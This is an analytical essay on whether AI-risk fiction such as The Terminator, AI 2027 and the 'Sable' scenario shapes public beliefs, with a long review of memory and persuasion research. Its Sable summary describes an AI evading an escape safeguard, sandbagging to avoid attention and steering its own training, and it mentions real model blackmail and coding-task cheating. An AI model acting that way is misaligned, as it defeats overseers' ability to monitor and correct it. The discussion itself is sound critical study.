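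Inference Magazine's review of *AI 2027* says the work can be read as a forecast or as speculative fiction meant to persuade readers of its authors' apocalyptic outlook, and recommends reading it both ways. Jasmine Sun, who interviewed Kokotajlo, described scenario writing as a method for "truth-seeking and advocacy". These two aims can conflict, because the vivid details that help an advocate also make the exact story less likely.

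### Sable and the charge of storytelling

Yudkowsky has also written a long AI story, despite his 2007 warning about fictional evidence. The middle part of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), his book with Nate Soares, is about Sable, an AI built by a fictional company, Galvanic. AI in Context's comparison of the book's scenario with its own retelling describes much of the plot. Sable spends sixteen hours on mathematics problems, running on 200,000 processors and reasoning mostly in strings of numbers instead of words. Its thoughts drift so far from human language that a safeguard against escape fails to trigger. It could prove the still-unproved Riemann hypothesis, but it holds back to avoid attention. It also words its reasoning so that the next round of training will strengthen the thoughts it wants to keep. A global pandemic eventually follows.

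Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, complain that the book offers parables where it should offer evidence. In the chapter on why AI would have the wrong goals, they count a roughly 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented AI called Mink, but found "effectively zero" empirical research to support its main claim. All three are founders of the AI company Mechanize, and they mention that critics say their work endangers the world, so they have a stake in the argument.

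Barnett and colleagues also object to an analogy in the book's online material, where Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI systems to captive dragons that will roast their owners once mature, however slowly they grow. The critics reply that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows whether slow growth would make them easier to manage. They say real language models have become much more controllable as developers found and fixed problems.

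Yudkowsky and Soares write on the book's website, though not in response to this essay, that the Sable scenario "isn't a prediction" and that any one path through the future is unlikely (*Resources for Part II*). They say they chose the plot because it was "plausible and easy to write" (*Why did you pick this setup?*). They also say the arguments in the first part of the book "ultimately carry the case", and they expect the real future to be stranger and messier than a good story could be.

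A forum user called S.K. replied to the Mechanize essay point by point and restated the book's chapters without the parables. In S.K.'s version, the fourth chapter says that an AI's goals will at best resemble what its training rewarded, which may differ from what its developers wanted. S.K. regards Yudkowsky's love of metaphor as an unfortunate quirk that makes sound arguments look weak. Someone else commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that the most dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, so people have to reason about it in advance.

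The restatement shows that the stories contain an argument, but not that the argument is right. Barnett and colleagues ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about existing systems, and don't insist on seeing a hostile superintelligence first. Yudkowsky and Soares list some real cases in their online material, including one model's blackmail and another's regular cheating on coding tasks, and say their theory of "alien drives" predicts these. Barnett and colleagues reply that blackmail and cheating are very human. The story of Sable doesn't help either side here, because they disagree about how to interpret the behaviour of real systems.

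Barnett and colleagues also use invented cases. They imagine a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office, and point out that someone determined to be suspicious could explain the cookies as a plot to poison everyone. This is a fair use of a story because it tests a pattern of reasoning and doesn't depend on how often coworkers poison each other.

### From possible to likely

A story can show that something is conceivable and explain how a mechanism would work, but it can't by itself show how likely the thing is, because the author decided what would happen.

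The defence of the *Terminator* comparison mostly stays within this limit, since both of its steps are claims about what "may" happen. skluug goes further in writing that people tell stories about AI turning on humanity "because, in the future, AI might turn on humanity." The films could equally have been made to sell tickets. The post also cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who said that *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* had helped to build political support for preparing against asteroids. Those films came out after people had watched a comet hit Jupiter, so the public had already seen a real impact. Ord wasn't optimistic about repeating that success with other catastrophic risks.

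Yudkowsky and Soares are careful about Sable itself. In *Isn't this AI stuff just science fiction?*, they say that people can't learn much from how often a subject appears in fiction, and cite H. G. Wells, who anticipated nuclear weapons in 1914 but described bombs that burned for days. They are less careful when they suggest that ten or a hundred stories, all showing different paths to ruin, might be "even more convincing", because two authors who expect ruin would probably write such stories whether or not they were right.

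They also invite unpersuaded readers to write their own detailed stories, which is a better test because it brings in people with different assumptions. They report that the optimistic stories tend to make AI unrealistically easy to align, meaning to give the goals its developers intend, or unrealistically powerless. But whether those assumptions are unrealistic is the question in dispute. A review in Lawfare calls the book's central thesis unproven because it depends on how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what happens before anyone builds a superhuman system. The Sable story assumes an answer to each of these questions. The AI in Context video changed Sable to work more like current models and kept the story going, which suggests that the mechanism doesn't need a technical breakthrough but doesn't show how likely it is.

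People who defend using fiction to think about AI risk can also mistake it for evidence. S.K. argues that AI systems would cooperate better than genetically enhanced humans, but gives as the example "AIs like Agent-4", a character from *AI 2027*. Yudkowsky caught himself making the same mistake with a character in a Vernor Vinge novel. S.K. also cites Theodore Dreiser's novel *An American Tragedy* as evidence that people don't always absorb the values they grow up with, but adds that Dreiser based it on a real case. Only the real case gives the claim some support.

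*AI 2027* is different because it does make claims about likelihood. It supports them with separate forecasts and research, and readers should judge the claims on that material rather than on how convincing OpenBrain seems. Some of its predictions are also easy to check, such as a 30 percent rise in the stock market and a 10,000-person protest against AI in Washington, both in 2026. Readers can also consider Kokotajlo's record. The team says he got many things wrong in a scenario he wrote in 2021 but correctly anticipated American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

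That record is a reason to take his forecasts of technology and policy seriously, but it is much weaker support for the scenario's endings, because none of the successes the team lists was about whether an AI would turn on its developers. The team wrote the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome, so including two endings doesn't mean the team thinks they are equally likely.

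## Whether people keep track of what they learned from fiction

Both sides of the argument about fiction make assumptions about memory. Yudkowsky thinks that people who know a film is invented can still reason from it as if it had happened. Friend's defence of learning from fiction depends on readers being able to learn the accurate parts of a story without believing the rest. Psychologists have tested what readers do, mostly with facts unrelated to AI.

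### The world's largest ocean

In the usual experiment, volunteers read a few short stories whose characters mention facts about the real world. In one version of a story, a character longs to cross the Pacific, which he calls the world's largest ocean. In another version he says the same about the Atlantic, and in a third he mentions the largest ocean without naming it. Each volunteer reads a mixture of right, wrong and neutral versions of different facts. After a few minutes of an unrelated task, such as putting numbers in order, everyone takes a general knowledge test that includes a question about the largest ocean. If people who read the wrong version answer "the Atlantic" more often than people who read the neutral one, the story must have caused the difference.

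Marsh, Meade and Roediger (2003), in *Learning Facts From Fiction*, ran three experiments of this kind. Reading a claim in a story made people more likely to give it as an answer, whether it was true or false, obscure or fairly well known. Rereading the stories strengthened the effect. A week later, the stories had the most influence on questions that people had also answered in the first session, probably because answering them had been a form of practice.

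A 2022 study shows how large the effect can be. Psychologists put 24 of the facts from the 2003 experiments into two stories, one about a medical student and one about a sea voyage. They gave both stories to 72 undergraduates and told them to leave a question blank if they didn't know the answer.

| What the story gave | Correct answers on the test | Planted wrong answers on the test |
|---|---|---|
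| The right answer | 51.4% | 3.5% |
| No answer | 30.6% | 4.6% |
| The wrong answer | 21.2% | 36.5% |

Students were about eight times as likely to give the planted wrong answer if they had read it in a story. But the stories also taught them facts, raising the share of correct answers from about 31 percent to 51 percent.

Reading the wrong version of a story raised the rate of planted answers by about 32 percentage points but lowered the rate of correct answers by only about 9, so most of the additional planted answers replaced a blank or a different wrong answer. The stories overrode some real knowledge, but they mainly filled gaps. Many people know little about advanced AI, so stories could fill many gaps there.

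The students had good reason to trust the stories, because novelists usually get facts about things like oceans right. This habit works well outside the laboratory, but the psychologists deliberately made it fail. The setting may also have inflated the effect, because students tested immediately after reading a story could reasonably suspect that the story contained the answers.

### Remembering the source and still getting it wrong

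Participants in the 2003 experiments kept some track of what they learned from fiction. They knew that they were using the stories to answer the questions, but reading a fact in a story also made them more likely to believe that they had known it before the experiment. This was true even of planted errors, which people rarely gave as answers unless they had read the stories.

A participant could correctly remember that a story called the Atlantic the largest ocean and still believe, almost certainly wrongly, that she had always thought so. These beliefs are compatible because people often come across familiar facts in novels. If she thinks the story only reminded her of something she already knew, remembering the story gives her no reason to doubt the claim. Someone who says that *The Terminator* merely illustrated a fear she already had may be right or may be making the same mistake, and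 she would have trouble telling which.

People can also remember a source without thinking to consult it. Marsh and Yang (2017), in *Believing Things That Are Not True*, describe a 1997 experiment in which students suggested ways to improve their university and came back a week later. One group saw a list of ideas and was asked who had thought of each. These students rarely claimed someone else's idea as their own. Another group, asked to come up with new ideas, repeated other people's suggestions much more often. They presumably remembered the sources about as well, but the task didn't prompt them to use that memory. In the same way, a person might correctly tell a pollster where she got her image of a robot uprising, but never think about the source when asked how dangerous AI is.

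*Learning errors from fiction* (2006) found that warning students about errors in fiction did not reduce their reliance on the stories.

### Children, older adults and people with dementia

In *Older, not younger, children learn more false facts from stories*, Fazio and Marsh (2008) studied children in the early school years. Children of all ages gave more correct answers after hearing the correct fact in a story, but only the older children repeated the false facts. The older children were also better than the younger ones at remembering where they had heard things. If people repeated errors from stories mainly because they had forgotten the source, the younger children should have made more of these errors.

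To explain this, Fazio and Marsh propose that children rely on different processes to repeat true and false facts from a story. A child may already half know a true fact, so the story only has to make it easier to recall. A false fact is usually new, so the child has to form a memory of it before she can repeat it, and older children are better at forming such memories.

Forgetting the source can't be the whole explanation, then, but it could contribute. In a made-up example, a younger child remembers 20 percent of the false facts she hears and forgets the source of half of those, while an older child remembers 60 percent and forgets the source of a quarter. If children repeated a false fact only when they had forgotten its source, the younger child would repeat 10 percent of them and the older child 15 percent. The older child would make more errors despite her better memory for sources,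 because she remembers more of the false facts.

Results from older adults fit this pattern. Marsh, Balota and Roediger (2005), in *Learning facts from fiction*, gave stories to younger adults, healthy older adults and people with very mild or mild Alzheimer's disease. All groups answered more questions correctly after encountering relatively well-known facts in the stories. Planted errors misled healthy older adults less than younger ones. The stories had less effect on people with Alzheimer's disease, and affected them most when they were reminded that the stories might contain the answers.

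The study's explanation relies on the difference between semantic memory, which holds general knowledge such as the names of oceans, and episodic memory, which holds particular events such as reading a story this morning. True facts in a story help mainly by activating semantic memory, while the effect of false ones depends more on episodic memory, which Alzheimer's disease damages early.

Planted errors therefore seem to most affect people with good memories. Much of the data in this field comes from undergraduates, whose memories are near their best, so figures like the 36.5 percent in the table probably overstate the effect on the general public.

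### Narrators who can't be trusted

The 2022 study also tested whether readers take a narrator's reliability into account. Each of the 72 students read one story with a responsible narrator who had a good memory and one with an undependable, forgetful narrator. They repeated about 41 percent of the planted errors from the reliable narrator and 32 percent of those from the unreliable one.

A second experiment, with 52 students, sharpened the contrast. A full-page introduction described the narrator, Wanda, either as intelligent with an excellent memory or as absent-minded and inclined to leave out or invent details. Students gave the planted answer 53 percent of the time when Wanda was described as credible and 39 percent when she was described as unreliable. They also gave more correct answers to those questions in the unreliable condition, which suggests that some of them relied on what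 they already knew.

The psychologists worried that students with unlimited time might have worked out what the experiment was about. In a third experiment, 105 students read the story one line at a time on a screen and then judged statements true or false as fast as they could. The students accepted about 71 percent of the false statements that came from the credible Wanda, 58 percent of those from the unreliable Wanda, and 42 percent of those that hadn't appeared in the story.

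Readers evidently kept some track of the source, even when they read and judged a statement in only about three seconds. But they adjusted only a little, when a large adjustment seems appropriate. Adjusting in this way is also slightly odd, because Wanda doesn't exist, and her excellent memory is no evidence that her creators checked their facts. Perhaps some students reasonably took a muddled narrator as a hint that the story contained deliberate mistakes. Others may have responded to Wanda as they would to a real person. If so, a film can make a claim about AI more convincing by giving it to a character who seems reliable. In *The Terminator*, a soldier from the future, who is as well informed as anyone in the story could be, explains what Skynet did.

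### Stories, lists and labels

None of this shows that fiction is unusually misleading, because people might pick up just as many errors from a textbook. Fazio, Dolan and Marsh made a useful comparison in *Learning misinformation from fictional sources* (2015). They had reason to expect that absorbed readers would learn more errors, because absorption may reduce their access to what they already know and so make them miss mistakes. They also had reason to expect the opposite, because readers busy following the characters and events may hardly notice a stray remark about an ocean.

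Two experiments compared the same kind of misleading references in a coherent story and in a list of sentences, matched in several ways. In both experiments, people picked up more errors from the list, although they found the story more engaging. Filling in missing letters while reading, which drew attention to individual words, led people to pick up more errors from the story but made no difference for the list. How people processed the text mattered more than how much it engaged them.

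This counts against the idea that absorption makes readers believe false information. It is less reassuring for films about AI, because the planted errors were peripheral details, while the claims people worry about are often the plot itself. A viewer concentrating on the plot of *The Terminator* may well forget which year the soldier comes from, but will probably remember that the computer turned against its makers.

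In experiments from 2014, Rapp and colleagues found that readers relied less on false claims when these appeared in stories with unrealistic settings, such as fantasy and science fiction. They suggested that a strange setting helps people keep the story separate from the real world. This should offer some protection against false claims about geography in a novel set on a distant planet, but it isn't clear how well it works for AI, where the strange part of the story is often what people have questions about.

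A label might have the same effect as a strange setting. Hartung, Withers and colleagues (2017), in *When Fiction Is Just as Real as Fact*, tested whether people read differently when they believe that a story is true. They recruited Dutch readers online and gave each one of four short stories by a young writer, none longer than about 900 words. They told half the readers that he was a columnist who always drew on a real event, and the other half that he made up his stories. The readers then filled in questionnaires about how absorbed they had been and what they thought of the story, and decided whether each of 16 drawings showed something that had happened in the story.

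The label made no difference to reading time, to any of the absorption scores or to performance on the drawings, which 1,742 people completed. With a sample that large, a sizeable effect would almost certainly have shown up. In earlier experiments, people read a text faster and remembered the events better when they thought it came from a newspaper rather than a novel. Hartung and colleagues suspect that those people were responding to the type of publication, since newspapers and novels differ in much more than whether their contents are true.

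The experiment didn't measure what readers believed afterwards. Someone can read a story the same way under either label and still remember which label it had. But the result casts doubt on one possible safeguard, that people read more guardedly or less attentively when they know a story is made up. If readers separate fact from fiction, they probably do so after reading.

### How memory separates fact from fiction

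In 2023, Gander and colleagues published a framework about that later sorting. They stress that people mostly sort correctly, as they must to function in the world, but argue that source monitoring alone can't explain this success.

Memories of fiction resemble memories of fact. People who read the same story later reported about equally clear and detailed memories of it, whether it had been labelled as fact or as fiction. This makes it hard to judge where a memory came from by how vivid it is. Vividness might help someone tell whether she locked the door or only imagined it, but it is less useful for a killer robot in a film, because she really did see and hear the robot on a screen. She also no longer has the cues that were obvious at the time, such as the cinema around her or the cover of the book.

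Another difficulty is that people often know something is fictional without remembering the source. Almost everyone knows that unicorns are invented and horses are real, but few could say where they learned it. Gander and colleagues therefore propose that a memory can be linked directly to the concept of fiction. They also think people use a memory's content to judge whether it is fictional, as when someone concludes that a talking dragon can't have come from the news. Source monitoring works alongside these two mechanisms, and any of the three can fail.

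A single work often mixes fact and invention, as Gander and colleagues also stress, which helps explain why the two are hard to separate in stories about AI. Viewers of *The Terminator* easily recognize that Los Angeles and nuclear missiles are real and that Skynet is invented. But the film also implies that an army might hand its missiles to a computer and that the computer might come to see people as a threat. Those ideas could apply outside the film, and viewers may remember them without noting whether they are fact or fiction.

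Reasoning from content is less reliable when technology is changing. When the film came out in 1984, a viewer who remembered a computer holding a fluent conversation could safely conclude that she had seen it in a story. The same inference would now mislead her. A person who learned early on to treat clever machines as fictional may keep doing so after the evidence has changed, and so underestimate some risks.

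The framework is a theory that Gander and colleagues offer partly to guide future experiments, but it fits the ocean studies well. A reader may know that the sailor in a story is fictional but have no reason to label what he says about the Atlantic as fictional too.

### Whether understanding a claim means believing it

Psychologists also disagree about whether people believe a claim as soon as they understand it, a dispute that goes back to the seventeenth century. Descartes held that people can understand an idea first and then decide whether to believe it, while Spinoza held that people accept an idea in understanding it and need a further step to reject it. If Spinoza was right, a tired or distracted audience could leave a cinema believing things they would otherwise have rejected.

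The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues devised the best-known tests of Spinoza's account. *Believe It or Not* (Hasson, Simmons and Todorov, 2005) describes one of them, a 1990 experiment in which people read made-up statements about the Hopi language, such as "a tica is a fox". After eight seconds, the word "true" or "false" appeared. On some trials people also had to react quickly to a tone, which interrupted them as they took in that word. Later they had to recall which statements had been true. The tone made little difference to accuracy on true statements (55 percent without it, 58 percent with it), but it reduced accuracy on false statements from 55 percent to 35 percent.

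In *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993), Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone reported further experiments showing that the errors could affect decisions. People acted as judges and read crime reports in which false statements appeared in red. Those who had to do another task at the same time recommended longer sentences when the false statements made the crime sound worse, even though they knew that red meant false.

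Hasson and colleagues thought that the Hopi result might depend on the odd statements. They reasoned that learning a tica isn't a fox tells a person almost nothing, so she can only store the original sentence with a mental note that it is false, and an interruption can easily destroy the note. But if she learns that a man doesn't own a television, she can store an impression of what he is like, perhaps bookish. They showed 20 students faces with statements of both kinds and interrupted some of the trials with a tone. The interruption made students misremember false statements as true only when learning that a statement was false told them little.

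Their second experiment tested suspended judgment more directly. Sixteen students read a statement about a man, for example that he thinks things turn out for the best, and then had to decide quickly whether a string of letters was a word. They recognised a related word, such as "optimist", faster when they knew the statement was true than when they hadn't yet been told. If understanding the statement had meant believing it, they should have been equally fast in both cases. The experiments were small, but they showed that the original result had another explanation.

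Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) narrowed the accept-first account further in *Plausibility matters*, a preregistered replication of the Hopi experiment that varied how plausible the statements were. The bias towards truth did not hold for implausible statements, which distracted participants seemed to record as false from the start. Some philosophers, including Mandelbaum and Quilty-Dunn, still defend Spinoza's view, and the philosophy paper *Belief* points out that information accepted under distraction carries over into later reasoning, as the prison sentences show.

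The findings of the ocean experiments don't depend on which side of this dispute is right, since people can come to believe a story's claims slowly as well as instantly. The result from Vorms and colleagues is the most useful for AI. If it applies to films, an inattentive viewer is unlikely to come away believing in time travel or liquid-metal robots, but might accept a background assumption that sounds reasonable. Rejecting implausible claims so quickly can also lead people to dismiss true claims about AI that sound outlandish. A distracted listener who judges such a claim false before considering the reasons for it is showing something very like absurdity bias.

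### From facts to forecasts

Most of these experiments depend on questions with known answers. The psychologists can call "the Atlantic" an error because anyone can look up the size of the oceans, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe in the same way.

People also reach the two kinds of answer differently. Someone asked for the largest ocean tries to recall a name, but someone asked about an AI catastrophe has probably never memorized a figure and has to construct one from whatever comes to mind. A planted fact could influence that process without appearing in the answer. Butler, Dennis and Marsh (2012), in *Inferring facts from fiction*, found that correct and incorrect statements in a story also affect people's memory for related information. However, a simple deduction about a fact in a story is very different from a judgment about the future of a technology,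 so the finding may not apply to such judgments.

The nearest evidence comes from research on how people imagine events they haven't experienced. In *Imagine this*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 208 people to picture themselves in a pandemic and then say what they had drawn on. People who took part before the COVID-19 lockdown reported using fiction, while those who took part after it began reported using their own experience. In a second study, which asked 248 people about a range of situations such as being stuck in a lift, people also drew on their own experience if they had been through something similar and relied on fiction if they hadn't.

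Nobody has lived through an AI catastrophe, so people asked to imagine one are in much the same position as the participants who pictured a pandemic before lockdown. They may also have news reports and expert arguments to draw on, but for many the most detailed material will be scenes from films. Using a scene to picture an event does not mean thinking the event likely. A person can imagine being stuck in a lift by remembering a thriller and still know that lifts hardly ever trap anyone, because she has thousands of uneventful rides to correct the impression the thriller left. She has no comparable experience of machines more capable than people, so she has much less basis for judging whether the scene she imagines is typical, exaggerated or too mild.

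## Whether stories change attitudes, in general and about AI

The ocean experiments measured people's quiz answers. Persuasion researchers measure how strongly people agree with a claim after a story suggests it, which is closer to what most people want to know about films and AI. They have done this many times with stories about ordinary subjects, but much less often with stories about AI.

### The Kidnapping

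Several of the general experiments use a short story called "The Kidnapping", in which a radical political group seizes a student named Brad. At the end, readers learn that his parents and friends staged the kidnapping with the help of an actor. During the story, the characters make remarks about the real world, for example about whether brushing is good for the teeth. Each reader gets a mixture of true and false remarks.

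In 1997 the psychologists Deborah Prentice, Richard Gerrig and Daniel Bailis gave students stories containing poorly supported claims, some of them blatantly false. Each story was set either at the students' own university or at another one. The students became more willing to accept the claims, but only when the story was set at the other university, perhaps because they read more critically about a place they knew. *Fictional narratives change beliefs* (Wheeler, Green and Brock, 1999) reports three experiments that repeated the work. The stories again changed beliefs, but the setting made no difference.

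The replications don't support the idea that people are most open to stories about subjects remote from their own lives, such as a war against robots. They also don't suggest that familiarity with a subject protects people. Appel and Richter (2007), in *Persuasive Effects of Fictional Narratives Increase Over Time*, mention a later experiment in which a story persuaded readers whether or not they had prior experience of its subject.

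Green and Brock, who devised the transportation questionnaire, thought that the reader's absorption mattered more. They gave people stories, including one about a murder at a shopping mall, and found that the most absorbed readers held beliefs closer to those the story implied. Telling readers that the story was fact or fiction made no difference to this, according to *The Problem of Evidence (2)*, a University of Cambridge blog post about the study. That fits the later Dutch experiment, in which a label didn't change how people read.

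The link between absorption and belief is harder to interpret than the effect of the story itself. Researchers can randomly assign people to read the murder story, but they can't randomly assign how absorbed each reader becomes. A reader who already feared violent strangers may find the story more gripping for that reason, and she would then score high on both absorption and fear even if the story hadn't changed her beliefs.

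### Whether the effect grows

Someone who watches *The Terminator* may dismiss its ideas because it is only a film. Two weeks later, she might remember the idea of a military computer turning on its operators but no longer connect it with the film, and so find it more persuasive than she did at first. Psychologists call this delayed increase in persuasion a sleeper effect. The classic explanation is that people forget a message's source sooner than its content.

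Pratkanis, Greenwald and colleagues distinguish two patterns that researchers have called the sleeper effect. In the sleeper effect proper, a message gains influence after a delay. In the relative sleeper effect, a message from a distrusted source catches up with one from a trusted source just because the trusted source's message loses influence. Only the first would make the film more persuasive in two weeks than it is tonight.

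Appel and Richter looked for this stronger pattern. The leading general theories of persuasion predicted the opposite, because according to them a change of mind lasts only if the person has thought hard about the arguments, and people following a plot rarely do. At the University of Cologne, 58 people read a German version of "The Kidnapping", for which the researchers had moved the setting to Heidelberg and added a love story. Another 23 read part of an unrelated novel. The kidnapping story contained eight true and eight false claims. Half of the participants rated their agreement with these claims right after reading, and the other half about two weeks later.

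Reading a false claim moved people away from the truth by 0.34 points on a nine-point scale when they answered immediately, and by 0.61 points when they answered two weeks later. The false claims affected people who enjoyed hard thinking no less than anyone else. True claims had little effect, probably because most readers already believed them.

This is the best-known evidence that fiction gains influence with time, but it is weaker than the two figures suggest. Different people answered at the two times, so the study did not track changes in any individual's beliefs. The statistically significant result was a wider gap between true and false claims, which grew from 0.34 to 0.76 points, and about a third of that increase came from the true claims. The growth for false claims alone was 0.27 points. Given the margins of error Appel and Richter report, chance could easily produce a difference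 that large between two groups of about 29 people.

They also didn't test whether readers had forgotten the source. They suggest a good test, reminding some readers of the story just before they give their ratings. If the growth comes from forgetting the source, the reminder should remove it.

Appel and Richter also cite a 1994 study by Gibson and Zillmann that is closer to the subject of risk. It compared accurate statistics about the consequences of carjackings with descriptions of particular incidents. The descriptions distorted people's impressions more after a week than at first. These were accounts of crimes, not fiction, but AI films raise a similar concern, because people may remember a vivid case and forget the information that would put it in proportion.

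### How large the effects are

A meta-analysis pools the results of many studies, so it gives a better idea of the usual size of these effects than any one experiment. *Long-term Persuasive Effects in Narrative Communication Research* (Oschatz and Marker, 2020) is a meta-analysis of 14 studies that compared a story with a non-narrative message, such as a brochure, and tested people both immediately and after a delay of one day to about six months.

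Measured by Cohen's *d*, the gap between two groups' averages divided by how much individuals typically vary, stories had an advantage of 0.14 at first and 0.16 later. An advantage of 0.14 is small. If one person were picked at random from each group, the person from the story group would be more persuaded than the person from the brochure group about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if stories had no advantage.

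| What the studies measured | Advantage of stories at once | Advantage later |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.02 | 0.11 |
| Attitudes | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| Intentions | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Behaviour | not measured | 0.15 |

The figures for beliefs are the most relevant to estimates of AI risk, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Stories did better at changing people's feelings and intentions. In the seven studies that used fiction, the later advantage was only 0.08 and could also have been due to chance. Absorption in the story seemed to explain very little of the immediate advantage and none of the later one, although few studies measured it.

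Oschatz and Marker conclude that the advantage of stories persists without growing. That doesn't refute Appel and Richter, because it is about the gap between two kinds of message. If a story and a brochure both lost half their influence in a month, or both gained influence, the gap could look much the same in noisy data. The advantage also declined slightly with longer delays, by 0.002 per day, which Oschatz and Marker describe as close to zero. But over 100 days, a steady decline at that rate would come to 0.2, more than the whole average advantage.

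People worried about films usually want to know what effect a story has compared with no story. A 2016 meta-analysis that included such comparisons found a larger effect on beliefs, a correlation of 0.17 across 37 tests with 7,376 people. This equals a *d* of roughly 0.35, or about 60 percent in the earlier example of two people picked at random. Its results were mixed on whether fiction persuades as well as true stories.

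Ma and Nan (2025) reviewed 30 systematic reviews in *The persuasive effects of narratives* and found that stories were more persuasive overall, but the evidence was mixed when stories were compared with statistics. So an AI company or a campaign group can't assume that a short story will persuade people better than good statistics.

None of these numbers measures the effect of *The Terminator*. Nearly all the studies that Oschatz and Marker pooled were about health, and their stories were often written to persuade. Participants also saw each story once, whereas people may see killer robots in dozens of films over their lives. Repeated exposure could have a much larger effect, or later films could add almost nothing to the effect of the first.

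### Dystopias and political violence

*It's the End of the World and They Know It* (Jones and Paris, 2018) reports three experiments on the political effects of dystopian fiction. The fiction made people more willing to justify radical political action, especially violence. The experiments found no evidence that it reduced people's trust in politics or their sense that they could influence politics.

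A plot therefore isn't a reliable guide to what the audience will take from it. A critic who knew only that these stories were about terrible governments might well have predicted a loss of trust. Similarly, a film about an AI takeover could leave viewers' estimates of the risk unchanged but alter their views on something else, such as whether sabotaging a data centre could be justified. Researchers who asked viewers only how dangerous AI is would miss this change.

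### Killer robots by another name

The earliest tests on AI dealt with weapons that choose their own targets. Campaigners for a treaty against these weapons call them "killer robots", and opponents accused the campaigners of using science fiction to frighten people. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested the accusation in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half of them about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". In another question, she compared dry military language with a phrase about "lethal robots".

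Carpenter's wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons, and nearly 40 percent strongly opposed them. She concluded that campaigners were "channeling popular concern about autonomous systems, not manufacturing it". A reader of the blog suggested that the label might instead make a serious subject seem like a comic book, and Carpenter replied that she had considered both possibilities. If the label did both, the two effects could have cancelled out.

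Carpenter and her colleague Kevin Young then ran a fuller experiment, which they published in 2018 and summarised for the politics site Good Authority. They gave another representative sample of 1,000 Americans a list of hit films and series, several of which featured killer robots, and asked which they had seen. Half answered this before the questions on autonomous weapons and half afterwards. If thinking about films makes people more afraid, the half that saw the list first should have been more opposed to the weapons.

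Neither the order of the questions nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on the sample as a whole. However, people who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to autonomous weapons. Asking about the films first strengthened that opposition, but only among the most devoted fans.

The two findings about fans deserve different amounts of trust. Young and Carpenter did not randomly assign people to watch science fiction, so the fans' greater opposition could have many causes. But they did randomise the order of the questions, so a difference between fans who saw the list first and fans who saw it last is evidence that the reminder had an effect. Even so, researchers who divide a sample into smaller groups have more chances to find a difference by luck, so it would be good for someone to repeat this result.

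Young and Carpenter suggest that most Americans oppose these weapons because of legitimate fears about the weapons themselves, noting that few respondents mentioned science fiction when explaining their views in their own words. This is reasonable evidence that people have other reasons, but the memory experiments showed that people often don't know where an idea came from.

Almost everyone already knows of *The Terminator*, so the results show only that one more reminder changes little for most people. They can't show what Americans would think of autonomous weapons if nobody had made a film about them.

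### Skynet, Siri and a sentence of text

Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021), in *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, showed people images of the film characters. In March 2020 they ran an experiment in a national survey of 1,936 American adults. Everyone read a definition of AI. Some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it could disrupt lives and end humanity, some read both statements and some read neither.

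The researchers also varied the pictures. Some participants saw an Amazon Echo speaker and the Siri logo, some saw two friendly-looking real robots, and some saw a Terminator, the Skynet logo and Ultron, the murderous AI in an *Avengers* film. The rest saw no pictures. Combining the four kinds of text with the four picture options gave 16 groups. All participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it with public money, and banning it. The researchers turned the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more support for AI.

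The pictures alone had no significant effect on support (*p* = .25, so differences this large would turn up about a quarter of the time even if the pictures did nothing). The text had a small effect. Support averaged 2.59 among people who read the hopeful sentence and 2.41 among those who read the frightening one. Neither group differed significantly from people who read neither sentence, who averaged 2.50.

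The pictures did seem to matter in combination with the text. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who read the frightening sentence and saw Skynet and Ultron, and highest (2.70) among those who read the hopeful sentence and saw the Echo and Siri. Bingaman and colleagues think people may have needed a sentence with the same message to know what to conclude from a picture.

The film images can account for only part of the 0.48 difference, because the two groups also read opposite sentences. These groups had the highest and lowest averages of 16 groups of about 120 people each, and with groups of that size, chance alone would typically put the highest and lowest about 0.3 points apart. The combined effect of the images and sentences is probably real, since the groups at the extremes were the ones anyone would have predicted, but it is smaller than 0.48. It explained about 1 percent of the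 variation in people's answers.

None of the three questions was about how likely AI was to cause harm. Someone who thinks AI is very dangerous may want more public funding for research to make it safer. A still picture is also very limited exposure to fiction, since it has no plot or characters to absorb anyone. The experiment is good evidence against the common complaint that newspapers turn the public against AI by printing a picture of a Terminator above an article. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of watching the whole film.

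### Watching a whole film

Appel, Krause and colleagues used whole films in *Meaning Through Fiction*. They randomly assigned 56 students to watch one of two science fiction comedies from 2012. In *Robot and Frank*, an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia befriends the robot that looks after him. *Safety Not Guaranteed* has nothing to do with robots and is about journalists who interview a man who says he has invented a time machine. The two audiences found their films equally absorbing.

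Afterwards, the students answered questions about robots that care for elderly people. Those who had seen *Robot and Frank* reported a much clearer idea of what such robots were and could do, scoring a full point higher on a five-point scale. About two weeks later, the difference was still 0.97 points.

But the film didn't make the students noticeably more willing to use a care robot themselves or for their relatives. The difference was 0.16 points at first and 0.12 later, and both could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the true immediate effect could be anywhere from a drop of about a third of a point to a rise of about two-thirds. The experiment rules out a very large change in attitudes, but it doesn't show whether there was a smaller one.

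Appel and colleagues emphasise an indirect effect. Students with a clearer idea of care robots were more likely to feel that the robots fitted their own principles, and those students were more willing to use one. The researchers calculate that the film raised willingness by 0.30 points through this chain. The film was randomly assigned, but the later links in the chain are only correlations between answers on the same questionnaire. A student who already liked robots might have given higher answers throughout. The overall difference in willingness was about half the size of the supposed indirect effect, so if the chain is real, something else about the film must have made students less willing. The researchers suggest that understanding a new technology better can also make it less appealing.

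The students' clearer idea of robots may be the most important result for AI risk. A student who has watched a robot cook and clean can name some chores a robot could do, but nobody checked whether her idea of real robots had become more accurate. Her detailed picture lasted at least two weeks, while what she wanted apparently changed little. If films about dangerous AI work the same way, they would mainly affect which scenario people imagine, not how worried they are.

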